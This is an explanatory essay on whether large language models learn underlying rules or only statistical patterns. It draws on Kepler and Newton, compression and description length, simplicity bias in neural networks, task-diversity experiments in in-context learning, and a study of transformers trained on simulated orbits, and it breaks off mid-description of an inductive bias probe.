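# Do large language models learn underlying generative rules or only statistical patterns?

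## What separates learning a rule from learning a pattern?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Researchers disagree about what the network learns as its predictions improve. It may learn the compact procedures that produced its data, such as the grammar behind sentences, the rules of chess behind recorded games, or the law of gravitation behind a table of planetary positions. Or it may learn a vast number of regularities that predict well near its training examples but need not hold elsewhere. The two can be impossible to tell apart on familiar cases, so the dispute is largely about how models handle unfamiliar cases.

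The idea that prediction might rely on an internal model of the world predates the field of artificial intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and tries out actions on it before taking them. AI researchers now use the term "world model" for an internal representation of a system's state and how that state changes. The rival hypothesis is a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of disconnected rules of thumb that each give the right answer only for some inputs.

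### How a language model learns

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In experiments on other data, a token can stand for a move in a board game or a planet's coordinate. In next-token training, the network receives a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's numerical weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The network learns P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), often from trillions of words, through a procedure that makes no reference to grammar, chess or gravity.

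Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's list with a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the philosophical debates, gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention allows the network to connect "it" with "class". The numbers the network computes as it processes an input are called its activations.

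A network trained only to predict the next token continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller dataset, such as a curated set of requests with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Here, "later training" means both methods. A chatbot that applies a rule correctly may have learned to do so in later training, in which case its success is weak evidence that models learn rules from next-token training.

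Researchers look inside a model with a probe, a small predictor trained to read some quantity, such as the position of a chess piece, from the model's activations while the model stays unchanged. Much of the cleanest probing work uses small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic data, where the experimenters chose the true rule and can check for it. Large models learn from text that no one has fully catalogued, so a finding about a small model of orbits or board games may not carry over to them.

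### Kepler, Newton and the trouble with "mere statistics"

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions in the sky accurately. Decades later Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a force that pulls each planet toward the sun and falls with the square of the distance. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses the two to distinguish a geometric fit, which predicts what happens next, from a mechanism, which explains why. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), the Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa says that both men's models worked well on one task, and in essentially the same way, but that Newton's ideas also generalised to new tasks. Newton's formulas also apply to cannonballs, tides and satellite launches.

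Rules are hard to separate from statistical patterns, even in the work of Kepler and Newton. The ellipse that Kepler fitted to planetary observations is a rule by any ordinary standard. Newton's law is also a regularity in the observations, so a learner that extracts it from data has found an unusually good pattern. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran into this difficulty in March 2023, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that good next-token prediction is "not statistics" and immediately corrected himself: "it is statistics but what is statistics?"

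The word "merely" is a similar problem in the claim that language models merely predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It overlooks later training, which optimises models for other things, and it treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does. A training objective determines which outputs score well, but many different internal procedures could produce those outputs.

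Asking whether a model has learned a rule or statistics therefore distinguishes almost no cases. It is more useful to ask what kind of regularity the model has learned and what one can do with it. Four tests help answer these questions.

One difference is that a generative rule is far more compact than the data it accounts for. The opposite extreme is Blockhead, an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, which converses by looking up every input in a giant table of all possible exchanges. Language models are not literally Blockheads, since they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only so much. But a pattern can be compact too. Kepler's ellipses take only a handful of numbers to specify, so they pass this test as easily as Newton's law of gravitation. Compactness is also hard to check in a language model, because nobody can see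 from the outside whether its billions of weights contain a short procedure.

The two astronomers do differ in whether they can reuse what they know on a new task. An astronomer who knows only the shapes of orbits must start over when the question changes from "where will the planet be?" to "how strong is the pull on it?" Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* and applied it to several models, including a transformer trained on orbits. They give a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and look at how it extrapolates. This reveals the model's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some functions over others when many fit the data.

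A third test is whether a model's answers stay correct under causal intervention, when someone changes one thing in the world instead of only observing it. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that researchers trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In their dataset, lesions photographed with a ruler were more often malignant, so the network learned to treat a ruler as a sign of malignancy. This helps with photographs from the same source, but placing a ruler beside a harmless mole shifts the network's answer toward cancer even though the mole hasn't changed.

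The remaining test is accuracy far from the training data. Statisticians distinguish interpolation, which is prediction in regions that the training examples cover well, from extrapolation, which is prediction in regions with little or no coverage. According to Millière and Buckner, the more careful sceptics grant that language models interpolate impressively but deny that they extrapolate reliably. It isn't obvious what counts as far. Mitchell describes a system that had become skilled at the video game Breakout, but whose performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels, a change that a human player would hardly notice. Genuine rules also have limited reach. Newton's law of gravitation gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, and physicists needed Einstein's theory to correct it. So this test, like the others, is a matter of degree.

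### A star that loses half its mass

A worked case shows how the tests come apart. A planet circles a star of mass M at distance r. Gravity supplies exactly the acceleration that circular motion requires, so v²/r = GM/r², where v is the planet's speed and G the gravitational constant. Hence v² = GM/r. The planet's energy, per unit of its own mass, is its energy of motion minus the depth of the gravitational well in which it sits:

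v²/2 − GM/r = −GM/(2r).

A negative total means that the planet is bound and cannot travel arbitrarily far away.

Now the star's mass suddenly halves. At that instant the planet is where it was and moves as fast as it did, but the well is only half as deep:

v²/2 − G(M/2)/r = GM/(2r) − GM/(2r) = 0.

A planet with zero total energy is on the border between bound and free, so it leaves on a parabola, ever more slowly, and never comes back. Its distance from the star is 2r/(1 + cos θ), where r is its distance at the time of the change and θ is the angle it has swept since. After a quarter turn it is at twice its original distance, which takes about 155 days for a planet that started on Earth's orbit.

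A learner that only continues the curve predicts the same circle as before. For day 155, it puts the planet at the old distance, about 153 degrees around the circle. A force rule given the new mass predicts the escape without further learning, and it also handles any other change of mass. If the new mass is fM, the planet's energy per unit mass is (GM/r)(½ − f), so the planet stays bound when f is above one half and leaves on a hyperbola when f is below it. Mitchell asks nearly the same question about how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun's mass rose by five percent. With f = 1.05, the orbit becomes a slightly smaller, slightly elongated ellipse, and the year shortens to about 332 days.

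Her question comes from a ladder of models that Jacob Andreas of MIT proposed, ordered by what a user can find out from them. The lowest rung is a look-up table, which holds fixed answers to fixed queries. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows tomorrow's positions, but no part of it represents the Sun's mass, so a user can't increase that mass by five percent and see what happens. Testing that change requires a simulator that includes forces.

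Halving the star's mass is a fair test only if the model is given the new mass or a few positions from after the change. A model that receives only earlier positions cannot tell that the mass changed, so its failure would not be evidence against a force rule. Conversely, a pattern learner could predict the escape correctly by interpolation if its training data included thousands of stars that suddenly lost mass. Whether the test detects a law or a memory of similar cases therefore depends on the training data, which is one reason small synthetic experiments are easier to interpret than tests of commercial chatbots.

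### Predicting, representing, computing, stating

If a model predicts the escape, people will say that it "has" the law of gravitation, but "has" can mean at least four different things.

The weakest claim is that the model predicts as if it had the rule, meaning its outputs agree with Newton's laws over some range of cases. Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from cognitive science between performance on a task and the underlying competence. Performance is evidence of competence, but other evidence can override it. A model can be right for the wrong reasons, because the test items appeared in its training data or because a shallow cue happens to go with the correct answer. It can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the competence being tested.

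A model might also represent the quantities in the rule. If a probe can predict the star's mass from the activations, on cases outside the probe's training data, then the activations contain information about the mass. But the model may not use that information to produce its output, and a successful probe alone cannot show whether it does.

To find out whether the model uses the star's mass in its computation, researchers make an activation edit. They change the activations so that the probe reads half the mass, leave the rest alone as far as they can, and check whether the predicted path opens from a circle into a parabola. Millière and Buckner add a check on the model's mistakes. When the model predicts a wrong orbit, they test whether the probe also reads a wrong mass and whether correcting that mass repairs the prediction. If both are true, there is reason to say that the model misrepresented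 the star. These results would still not show that the model has learned the whole law. A bag of heuristics could also use the mass, with one rule of thumb for heavy stars and another for light ones, without combining mass and distance in the inverse-square way.

Finally, a model might state the rule in words. Large language models are trained on many physics textbooks and can recite Newton's law of gravitation, while a small transformer trained on coordinates cannot, because it has no words. Stating a rule and applying it are separate abilities in people too. Most English speakers cannot explain the agreement rules they follow, and a student can write down F = GMm/r² without being able to solve problems with it.

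### Where the disputants stand

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave sceptics their best-known phrase. It argues that languages pair form with meaning, and that training data contain only form. On this view, a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilistic information about how they combine, with no reference to meaning. It has no intention to communicate and no model of the world. Readers find its text coherent, the paper says, because humans cannot help treating fluent language as the work of a mind. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had already made the point about form and meaning with a thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on a telegraph cable. The argument is mainly about meaning and bears on rules only in part, because probabilistic information about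 how forms combine could in principle include a complete grammar. Experiments can most directly check the claim that language models lack any model of the world.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the sceptical, or deflationary, view that language models are not sensitive to underlying structure. On this view, they rely on counts of which short word sequences occur together, or at best on a broader set of complex heuristics built on shallow correlations. The paper considers findings about the models' inner workings as evidence on whether this view is right.

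Sutskever took the opposite side in the 2023 interview. He argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, and that compressing the statistics of what people write requires a grasp of the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind them. This depends on how well the model predicts, since Kepler predicted well within one solar system without a force law. The claim is stronger when the data are more varied, because no single ellipse fits planets around stars of many different masses, but it does not specify how good the prediction must be before it requires understanding. Sutskever has since become more critical of current models. In Patel's second interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that they generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique,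 while a more gifted classmate practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and has the better career. He suggested that later training may be partly to blame, since companies tend to choose reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. This criticism is compatible with his earlier claim, which concerned what ideal prediction would require.

Mitchell takes a position between the camps. Her essay suggests that the key to human understanding is having world models that are compressed, capture causes and can be run as simulations. She likens some of what researchers have found in language models to maps, such as the way the internal coordinates of place names reflect geography. More tentatively, she compares the models' ability to track who is doing what in a story to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. As of 2025, she saw little evidence of detailed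 causal simulators. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* quotes her as saying that the core of understanding is being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation. Researchers in natural language processing split almost evenly when a 2022 survey asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

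Millière and Buckner don't give a single verdict. They think neither the training objective nor a benchmark score can decide the matter, and they call for controlled behavioural experiments combined with interventions on a model's internals. Their minimal definition of a world model requires that a system's internal structure mirror the relations in some domain, and that its success at the task depend on this mirroring. Small transformers trained on board games appear to meet this definition. They say it is more controversial whether large models meet it for the real world. They also describe two stricter requirements: that the representation be globally coherent, and that the system can run it "offline" to work out what would happen if things were different. Predicting what would happen if a star were halved requires the second. People can agree on nearly all the evidence and still disagree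 about whether a model has a world model, because they apply different requirements.

### Would a world model amount to understanding?

*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) questions the assumption, common in the debate, that a system with a good world model would understand the world as people do. Its main example is Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment about a computer made of spring-loaded dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone places 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips the first one, and the falling chains check for divisors. If they find one, a row called the divisor stretch falls. With 641, that row never falls. Tracking every domino shows only that the neighbouring dominoes did not fall either, and so on back to the start. The explanation is that 641 is prime, which is not a fact about any individual domino.

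Their other examples are similar. Henri Poincaré observed that someone can check every step of a proof and still not see why the steps come in that order. Karl Popper said much the same about Niels Bohr's atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only in sharp lines. In Popper's view, someone who can picture the jumps but does not know what they were meant to explain does not understand the theory as the solution to a problem.

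One could reply that "641 is prime" is simply another state, which a richer world model would include. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply and argue that if states may be as abstract as one likes, one can patch any failure by adding more of them, which makes it impossible to refute the hypothesis that a system has a world model. This is a good point against patches made after the fact. It has less force against an experimenter who names the abstract quantity in advance, trains a probe for it and edits the activations, because that experiment can fail. Compactness and reuse also favour the abstract account here, since primality replaces thousands of domino positions with one property and applies equally to a prime-tester made of wires. I think of a rule as something one finds at a particular level of description, and the domino example shows that one can miss it by looking at the wrong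 level.

The Bohr case is harder for the four tests to handle. A model could predict spectral lines for atoms absent from its training data and give correct answers when someone changed the charge of the nucleus, yet contain nothing that corresponds to Bohr's reasons for proposing the theory. It would still have learned the rule by all four. Gupta and Pruthi claim that even a good world model is not the same as understanding, but they do not conclude that AI systems lack understanding or could never acquire it.

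## Does predicting the next token reward finding the law?

Sutskever claims that predicting the next token well requires a grasp of whatever produced the text. A related but more precise argument starts from the information-theory theorem that a model that predicts data well can also compress them. The tightest compression of a table of planetary positions would seem to be a law of motion plus a few starting values. If training pushes a model towards better compression, it should therefore also push the model towards the law. The steps after the theorem need conditions that ordinary training does not guarantee.

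### Loss as code length

The loss that next-token training reduces is a measure of surprise. For each token it is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. Over a sequence x₁, …, xₙ the total is

L = −Σᵢ log₂ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The average of this quantity over the data is the cross-entropy loss. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that it is also, in effect, the length of a message. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how to write that message with arithmetic coding. The sender and the receiver hold copies of the same model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per possible token, each as wide as the token's probability. She keeps the piece for the token that comes first, divides that piece in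 the same way for the next token, and so on. If the model gives "the" a probability of 1/4 and then gives "planet" 1/8, the two-word text gets an interval 1/32 wide. A binary fraction of about −log₂(1/32) = 5 digits, plus one or two for rounding, identifies that interval. The receiver repeats the divisions to recover the text.

Lowering the loss and shortening the code are therefore the same thing. That equivalence is the first of three steps in the compression argument:

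1. Lower loss means a shorter code for the data.
2. The shortest code for the data contains the rule that generated them.
3. Training lowers the loss, so it moves the model towards the rule.

The idea is older than language models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it through Jorma Rissanen's 1978 work on learning as compression to a prize for compressing Wikipedia that Marcus Hutter, one of Delétang's co-authors, set up in 2006. Delétang and colleagues endorse a strong form of it, that "a model that compresses well generalizes well".

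### The bits that the loss leaves out

The receiver can't decode anything without the model, so a strict count of the code should include the model's weights, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes. Delétang and colleagues did this count for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Chinchilla compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 percent of its original size, compared with 32.3 percent for the common program gzip. But the weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and including them brings the total to 14,008 percent of the original size. The researchers estimate that such models achieve real compression only on terabytes of data or more.

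The inference from short codes to rules depends on counting the size of the model as well as the length of the encoded data. A lookup table of the training data would give a loss of zero, and only its size would count against it, but the training loss doesn't include that size.

In one sense, a huge network can be a short description of its data, because the data can be sent without the weights. In prequential coding, the sender and receiver start from the same untrained network. The sender encodes a batch of data with the current weights, the receiver decodes it, and both train their copies on that batch before moving to the next. The total message length is the sum of the losses on each batch, measured before training on it, plus the length of the training program, which is short. A learner that picks up a rule from a few examples keeps this total low, while a look-up table does badly because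 it can't predict an answer until it has stored it. Ordinary training does not minimise this total, however, because each update lowers the loss on the current batch and the objective does not reward learning something sooner.

### What the shortest code contains

Rissanen's principle, minimum description length, makes the full count explicit. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises

length of the rule + length of the data given the rule.

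A rule belongs in the description if it saves more bits than it takes to write down. Ray Solomonoff had described an ideal version in 1964. His predictor averages the predictions of every possible program, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that short programs count for more. Suppose that one of those programs, q, gives the true probabilities. Since q is part of the average, the probability S(x) that Solomonoff's predictor gives to the data is at least 2^(−ℓ) q(x). Taking logarithms yields

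−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ.

The ideal predictor's total loss thus exceeds that of the true rule by at most the length of the rule. If the rule takes 10,000 bits to write, the excess is at most 10,000 bits, whether the data contain a thousand tokens or a trillion. The predictor's errors must therefore become rare as the data grow. This is the best support for the second step of the argument.

But no algorithm can compute Solomonoff's predictor. A learner with limited computing time may also fail to find a short program that generates its data. A good cipher with a 128-bit key can produce an endless stream of digits from a program of a few thousand bits, yet the stream looks like noise to anyone without the key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) draws on cryptography to define "epiplexity", the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data under a limit on computation.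 The rest of the description counts as randomness for a learner with that limit, even if a more powerful learner could explain it. By this standard, the best description a transformer can reach might well be a set of heuristics. For example, a network with a fixed number of layers may predict chess results better with rules of thumb than with an exact search it cannot finish.

Solomonoff's bound also concerns only the total loss on the data at hand. When two short programs make the same predictions, the bound gives no reason to think the learner has found one rather than the other.

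### Kepler and Newton at the same price

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes planetary orbits using coordinates between −50 and 50 times the distance from Earth to the Sun, and sorts each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins. Without any knowledge of where a planet is, encoding one coordinate takes log₂ 7,000 ≈ 12.8 bits, and encoding a position, which has two coordinates, takes about 25.5 bits. Each sequence holds 1,000 positions, so encoding a sequence this way takes about 25,500 bits, assuming for simplicity that all the positions belong to one planet.

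Describing an elliptical orbit and its timing takes five numbers: the orbit's size, elongation, and orientation, the period, and the moment of closest approach to the star. Using Newton's law also takes five: two for the planet's starting position, two for its velocity, and one for the star's mass. At a generous 30 bits per number, either description takes 150 bits and replaces 25,500 bits.

Each description also needs a program that turns the five numbers into positions. One program may be shorter than the other, but a learner needs only one copy of it for all 10 million training sequences. A difference of 1,000 bits between the programs would therefore come to 0.0001 bits per sequence, and the ordinary training loss does not include program length at all.

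Newton's description still needs as many numbers as Kepler's when a star has several planets. In Newton's description, all the planets share the star's mass, so K planets need 4K + 1 numbers. Describing each ellipse separately takes 5K, but Kepler also found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's size, with the same constant for every planet of a star. Using that shared constant reduces his total to 4K + 1.

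In the real solar system, Newton's law would predict orbits better than perfect ellipses do, because planets also pull on one another. Jupiter shifts Saturn slightly away from a perfect ellipse, and Newton's law predicts the shift. Because these pulls are small, the experimenters left them out of their simulation. The simulated orbits were therefore exact ellipses, and Newton's law would not have predicted them any better, however many more orbits were added. Learning the law would not have lowered the training loss any further than learning the ellipses, and by the researchers' tests the transformer did not learn it.

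### When a shared law saves bits

Newton's law becomes worth learning once the data include more than orbits, such as the forces on planets, the flights of cannonballs and the heights of tides. Knowing that orbits are ellipses doesn't help predict these, so a learner without the law needs a separate pattern for each. A learner with the law can work out the star's mass from a planet's path and, if the planet's mass is known, calculate the star's pull on it without learning another pattern.

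Most of that saving, though, is in the length of the rules, which the training loss does not measure. A pattern fitted to a million tide records from one harbour will predict the next record about as well as the law of gravitation does. The law lowers the loss only where examples are scarce, such as the first few forces recorded in a new solar system. The data that most favour a law would therefore cover many situations, with only a few examples of each.

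Text from the internet is partly like that. A rule that improves the prediction of one token in a million, saving five bits each time, would save five million bits over a trillion tokens. That is far more than it takes to write down any law in a physics textbook, so an ideal compressor would include the rule. Yet the rule lowers the average loss per token by only five millionths of a bit. Training follows noisy estimates of that average, each taken from one batch, and common words and phrases produce a much stronger signal. A model is therefore likely to learn rules that matter in nearly every sentence, such as those of grammar, long before rules that rarely matter. The text also contains statements of Newton's law, but predicting the words of such a statement requires only training on similar ones.

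Some of Delétang and colleagues' results fit this emphasis on variety. They trained a small transformer, with 3.2 million weights, on the first 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. It compressed the full gigabyte to 17 percent of its original size, far better than gzip. But when it compressed patches of photographs, the output was more than twice the size of the original. Chinchilla had also trained mainly on text, but on a wide range of it. It compressed the same patches better than PNG, a format designed for images, by adapting to the pixels as it read them. Chinchilla is also thousands of times larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of size. It does show that a model with a low loss on familiar text can do either well or badly on other kinds of data.

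For some data, good prediction requires capturing their structure. If a process has hidden states that affect what comes next, the best possible predictor has to track how probable each state is. In general, however, a low loss doesn't determine which of many possible functions a model has learned.

### Many functions fit the same data

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence is compatible with more than one theory. Machine learning researchers also call it the Rashomon effect, because many different models predict equally well.

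Even in a small problem, many rules can fit the same data. A function with seven yes-or-no inputs has 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations. If its answer is also yes or no, there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. A learner that has seen the answers for 64 combinations can rule out most of these functions, but 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion, still fit. For each unseen combination, exactly half of the remaining functions answer yes and half answer no. If all of them were equally likely to be the true one, every method of guessing would be right half the time on average on these combinations.

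David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem makes the point more general. No learning algorithm does better than any other on unseen cases when performance is averaged over all functions that could have generated the data. A learner can therefore generalise well only if it has an inductive bias towards some of the functions that fit the data, and that bias matches the world.

Learning is possible despite the theorem because real-world functions are not drawn at random. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure and that the biases of neural networks suit it. A counting argument shows how rare such structure is. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one in a million strings of n bits can be shortened by more than 20 bits. Ordinary text and photographs can be shortened by far more than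 that. A learner that prefers compressible functions would have a good chance of being right about such data, and its preference would add the penalty for complexity that the training loss lacks.

### Do networks prefer simple functions?

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested whether untrained networks favour simple functions. They took a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, gave it random weights up to ten billion times, and recorded which of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions it computed each time. If every function had been equally likely, they would almost never have seen the same one twice. Instead, a few functions came up repeatedly, and all the frequent ones were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could describe their 128 answers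 briefly. The researchers estimate that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude, extrapolating from a curve that fits the observed frequencies.

Even if random networks prefer simple functions, that may not be why trained networks generalise. Testing this requires changing the preference and seeing whether generalisation changes too. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) weakened the preference in one type of network by drawing its starting weights from a wider range. They trained the original and altered networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. The network with the weaker preference did much worse on simple target functions, and both did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data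 never did better than chance. Image classifiers showed the same pattern.

A preference for simple functions has to be large to outweigh the greater number of complex ones. Even in the weaker network, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. Functions that take ten more bits to describe are about a thousand times as numerous, so each has to be about a thousand times less probable to offset their number. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the 2025 version of the paper, describes the normal networks' bias as one that "exactly counteracts" this growth.

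This is good evidence that networks have something like the missing penalty for complexity, but only partial evidence that they find laws. The experiments concern classification, and Mingard and colleagues leave open what happens with continuous quantities such as a planet's position. They also suspect that the progress of models like GPT-4 depends on biases well beyond simplicity. In their small system, the network with the strong bias toward simplicity usually learned a function simpler than the true one.

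More seriously, a simple function can also be a shortcut that fails outside the training context. The rule "a ruler in the photograph means cancer" is far simpler than any correct account of skin lesions. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that an easy solution to a problem that has gone unsolved for decades is probably such a shortcut, and that learners should sometimes avoid it. A preference for simplicity also cannot distinguish Kepler's laws from Newton's when their descriptions of the data are equally short.

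### Memorised tasks against a general method

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) built a clean test of the compression argument. A transformer could either memorise or learn a general rule, and the researchers could calculate exactly what predictions each would produce. The test uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

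Each training sequence holds 16 examples of one task. An example is a list x of eight random numbers followed by y = w·x + noise, where w is a list of eight hidden coefficients that stays the same throughout the sequence. The transformer has to predict each y. The coefficients come from a fixed pool of M tasks, which the experimenters drew at random before training. There are two natural strategies:

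- Memorising: store all M lists of coefficients, check how well each fits the examples so far, and predict with a weighted average. If Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i and σ² is the variance of the noise, its weight is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²).
- The general method: assume that the coefficients could be anything and estimate them from the examples alone. The best estimate is ridge regression, ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X and y collect the examples seen so far and I is the identity matrix.

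Memorising gives the lowest possible training loss, because every training task comes from the pool. Memorising fails on new tasks unless the pool is so large that some stored task is always close. The general method does slightly worse in training but is the best possible on new tasks.

With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformer behaved like the memorising strategy. With more, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of extra training data depended on whether the pool was above or below a threshold, which lay between roughly 16,000 and 33,000 tasks. Below it, training on more sequences per task brought the model closer to memorising. Above it, more sequences from the same pool brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would still have given a lower loss.

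On new tasks, the transformer did better than a memorising strategy whose stored tasks the researchers had blurred by the best possible amount. This is evidence against the idea that the network had simply run out of room and stored a blurred version of the pool. A smaller transformer switched earlier, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. A training penalty on large weights also lowered the threshold, but it reduced accuracy somewhat.

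The transformer found the general rule even though the rule did not have the lower loss, so something in the architecture or the training procedure favoured it. This is nearly the reverse of the simple compression argument. It fits the full description-length version much better, because the memorising strategy must store eight coefficients per task, or about 260,000 numbers at the threshold, while ridge regression stores none of them.

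Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this trade-off into a formula. They treat a transformer's prediction as a blend of the two strategies. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

Here N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training tasks. ΔK depends on how much more complex the memorising strategy is. They estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing its code and stored data with ordinary software. They set the constants α and γ, and a third inside ΔK, by fitting the formula to trained transformers.

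Early in training, N is small, the complexity term dominates, and the model uses the general method. As N grows, the better fit of memorising gradually outweighs its complexity, and the model may stop using a general solution it had already learned. With a more diverse pool, ΔK is larger and the change comes later. The researchers tested the formula on regression, classification, and predicting the next ball from an urn. With three fitted constants, it accounted for 97 percent of the variance in the transformers' predictions on regression, and did similarly well on the other two tasks.

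The formula leads to a disagreement about whether a model above the threshold eventually memorises. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold the model came steadily closer to ridge regression, even when they trained the small version for two million steps. Wurgaft and colleagues report that in their urn task, models still drift towards memorising at high diversity, but very slowly. They argue that much of what looks like a permanent switch is a delay that grows faster than the number of tasks, though they allow that the delay could become infinite once the two strategies make nearly the same predictions. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) leans more towards a real threshold, proposing a critical diversity above which a model keeps the general solution permanently. It supports this with measurements of how the time before memorising diverges.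 The two accounts may be hard to distinguish in any finite training run.

Other recent work confirms that task diversity matters, but complicates the picture of two rival solutions. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss falls steadily with either 10 or 100 tasks, but the loss on new tasks rises with 10 and falls with 100. The training curve alone therefore doesn't show which solution a model is approaching. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) finds that greater diversity improves performance on new tasks. It also worsens performance on the training tasks if the learner works with fixed features, whereas the improvement is the main effect if the learner develops its own. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer that ends up combining memory and context, after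 a period in which the competing strategies helped each other to develop. The simple solution doesn't always come first either, since networks that learn modular addition can memorise long before they generalise.

The new tasks in the regression experiment have unfamiliar coefficients, but they keep the same linear form, and their coefficients come from the same bell-shaped distribution as those in the pool. They are therefore closer to new cases of the same law than to a new law. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) goes somewhat further. It shows that a model can handle tasks that had zero probability in training if the training tasks are diverse enough, where diversity is defined by the low-dimensional subspaces the tasks come from. The theory covers a simplified model, but experiments with GPT-2-type transformers agreed with it.

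It is uncertain whether these results apply to large language models, for two reasons. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks are less biased towards simple solutions and memorise more, so a larger model may need more varied data before it learns a general rule. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks and measure their diversity. Without such a measure, researchers cannot predict whether the training text for a particular skill is varied enough for a model to learn a rule rather than memorise cases.

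## Does a transformer trained on orbits find the law of gravitation?

Three research groups have looked for Newton's law of gravitation in transformers trained only on simulated orbits. They agree that such a model can predict positions very accurately but disagree about whether it contains anything like the law, partly because they use different standards for deciding whether it does.

### Twenty billion coordinates

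For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and his colleagues simulated 10 million planetary systems. Each has up to ten planets and a star with 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. The orbits are 0.3 to 42 times the size of Earth's. Each training sequence lists 1,000 planet positions, recorded at one-week intervals in half of the sequences and six-month intervals in the rest. With two coordinates per position, the training data contains 20 billion tokens. The transformer has 109 million weights, which is small by current standards.

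On systems outside its training data, the model's predictions reach an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. But planets often move little between observations, so a forecast that repeats the planet's last position would also score high. Judging by the paper's error figures, it would score above 0.998 if variation is measured from each orbit's average position. Longer forecasts are better evidence that the model predicts motion well. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error is roughly a thousandth of the error from repeating the last position.

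The simulation places each planet on its ellipse by solving Kepler's equation, without adding up forces, so accurate positions alone can't show that the model learned the law of gravitation. The remaining question is whether the model learned anything that carries over to other tasks.

### A hundred small datasets

Vafa's team tested for this with the few-example method described earlier, which they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it retrains the whole model. For orbits it works as follows:

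1. Six numbers describe the true state of a planet and its star at any moment: the two masses, and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star.
2. The researchers choose 100 orbits, pick one moment from each, and label that moment with a weighted sum of its six numbers. The weights are random, except that the researchers draw 50 sets and keep the one whose labels best preserve the distances between states.
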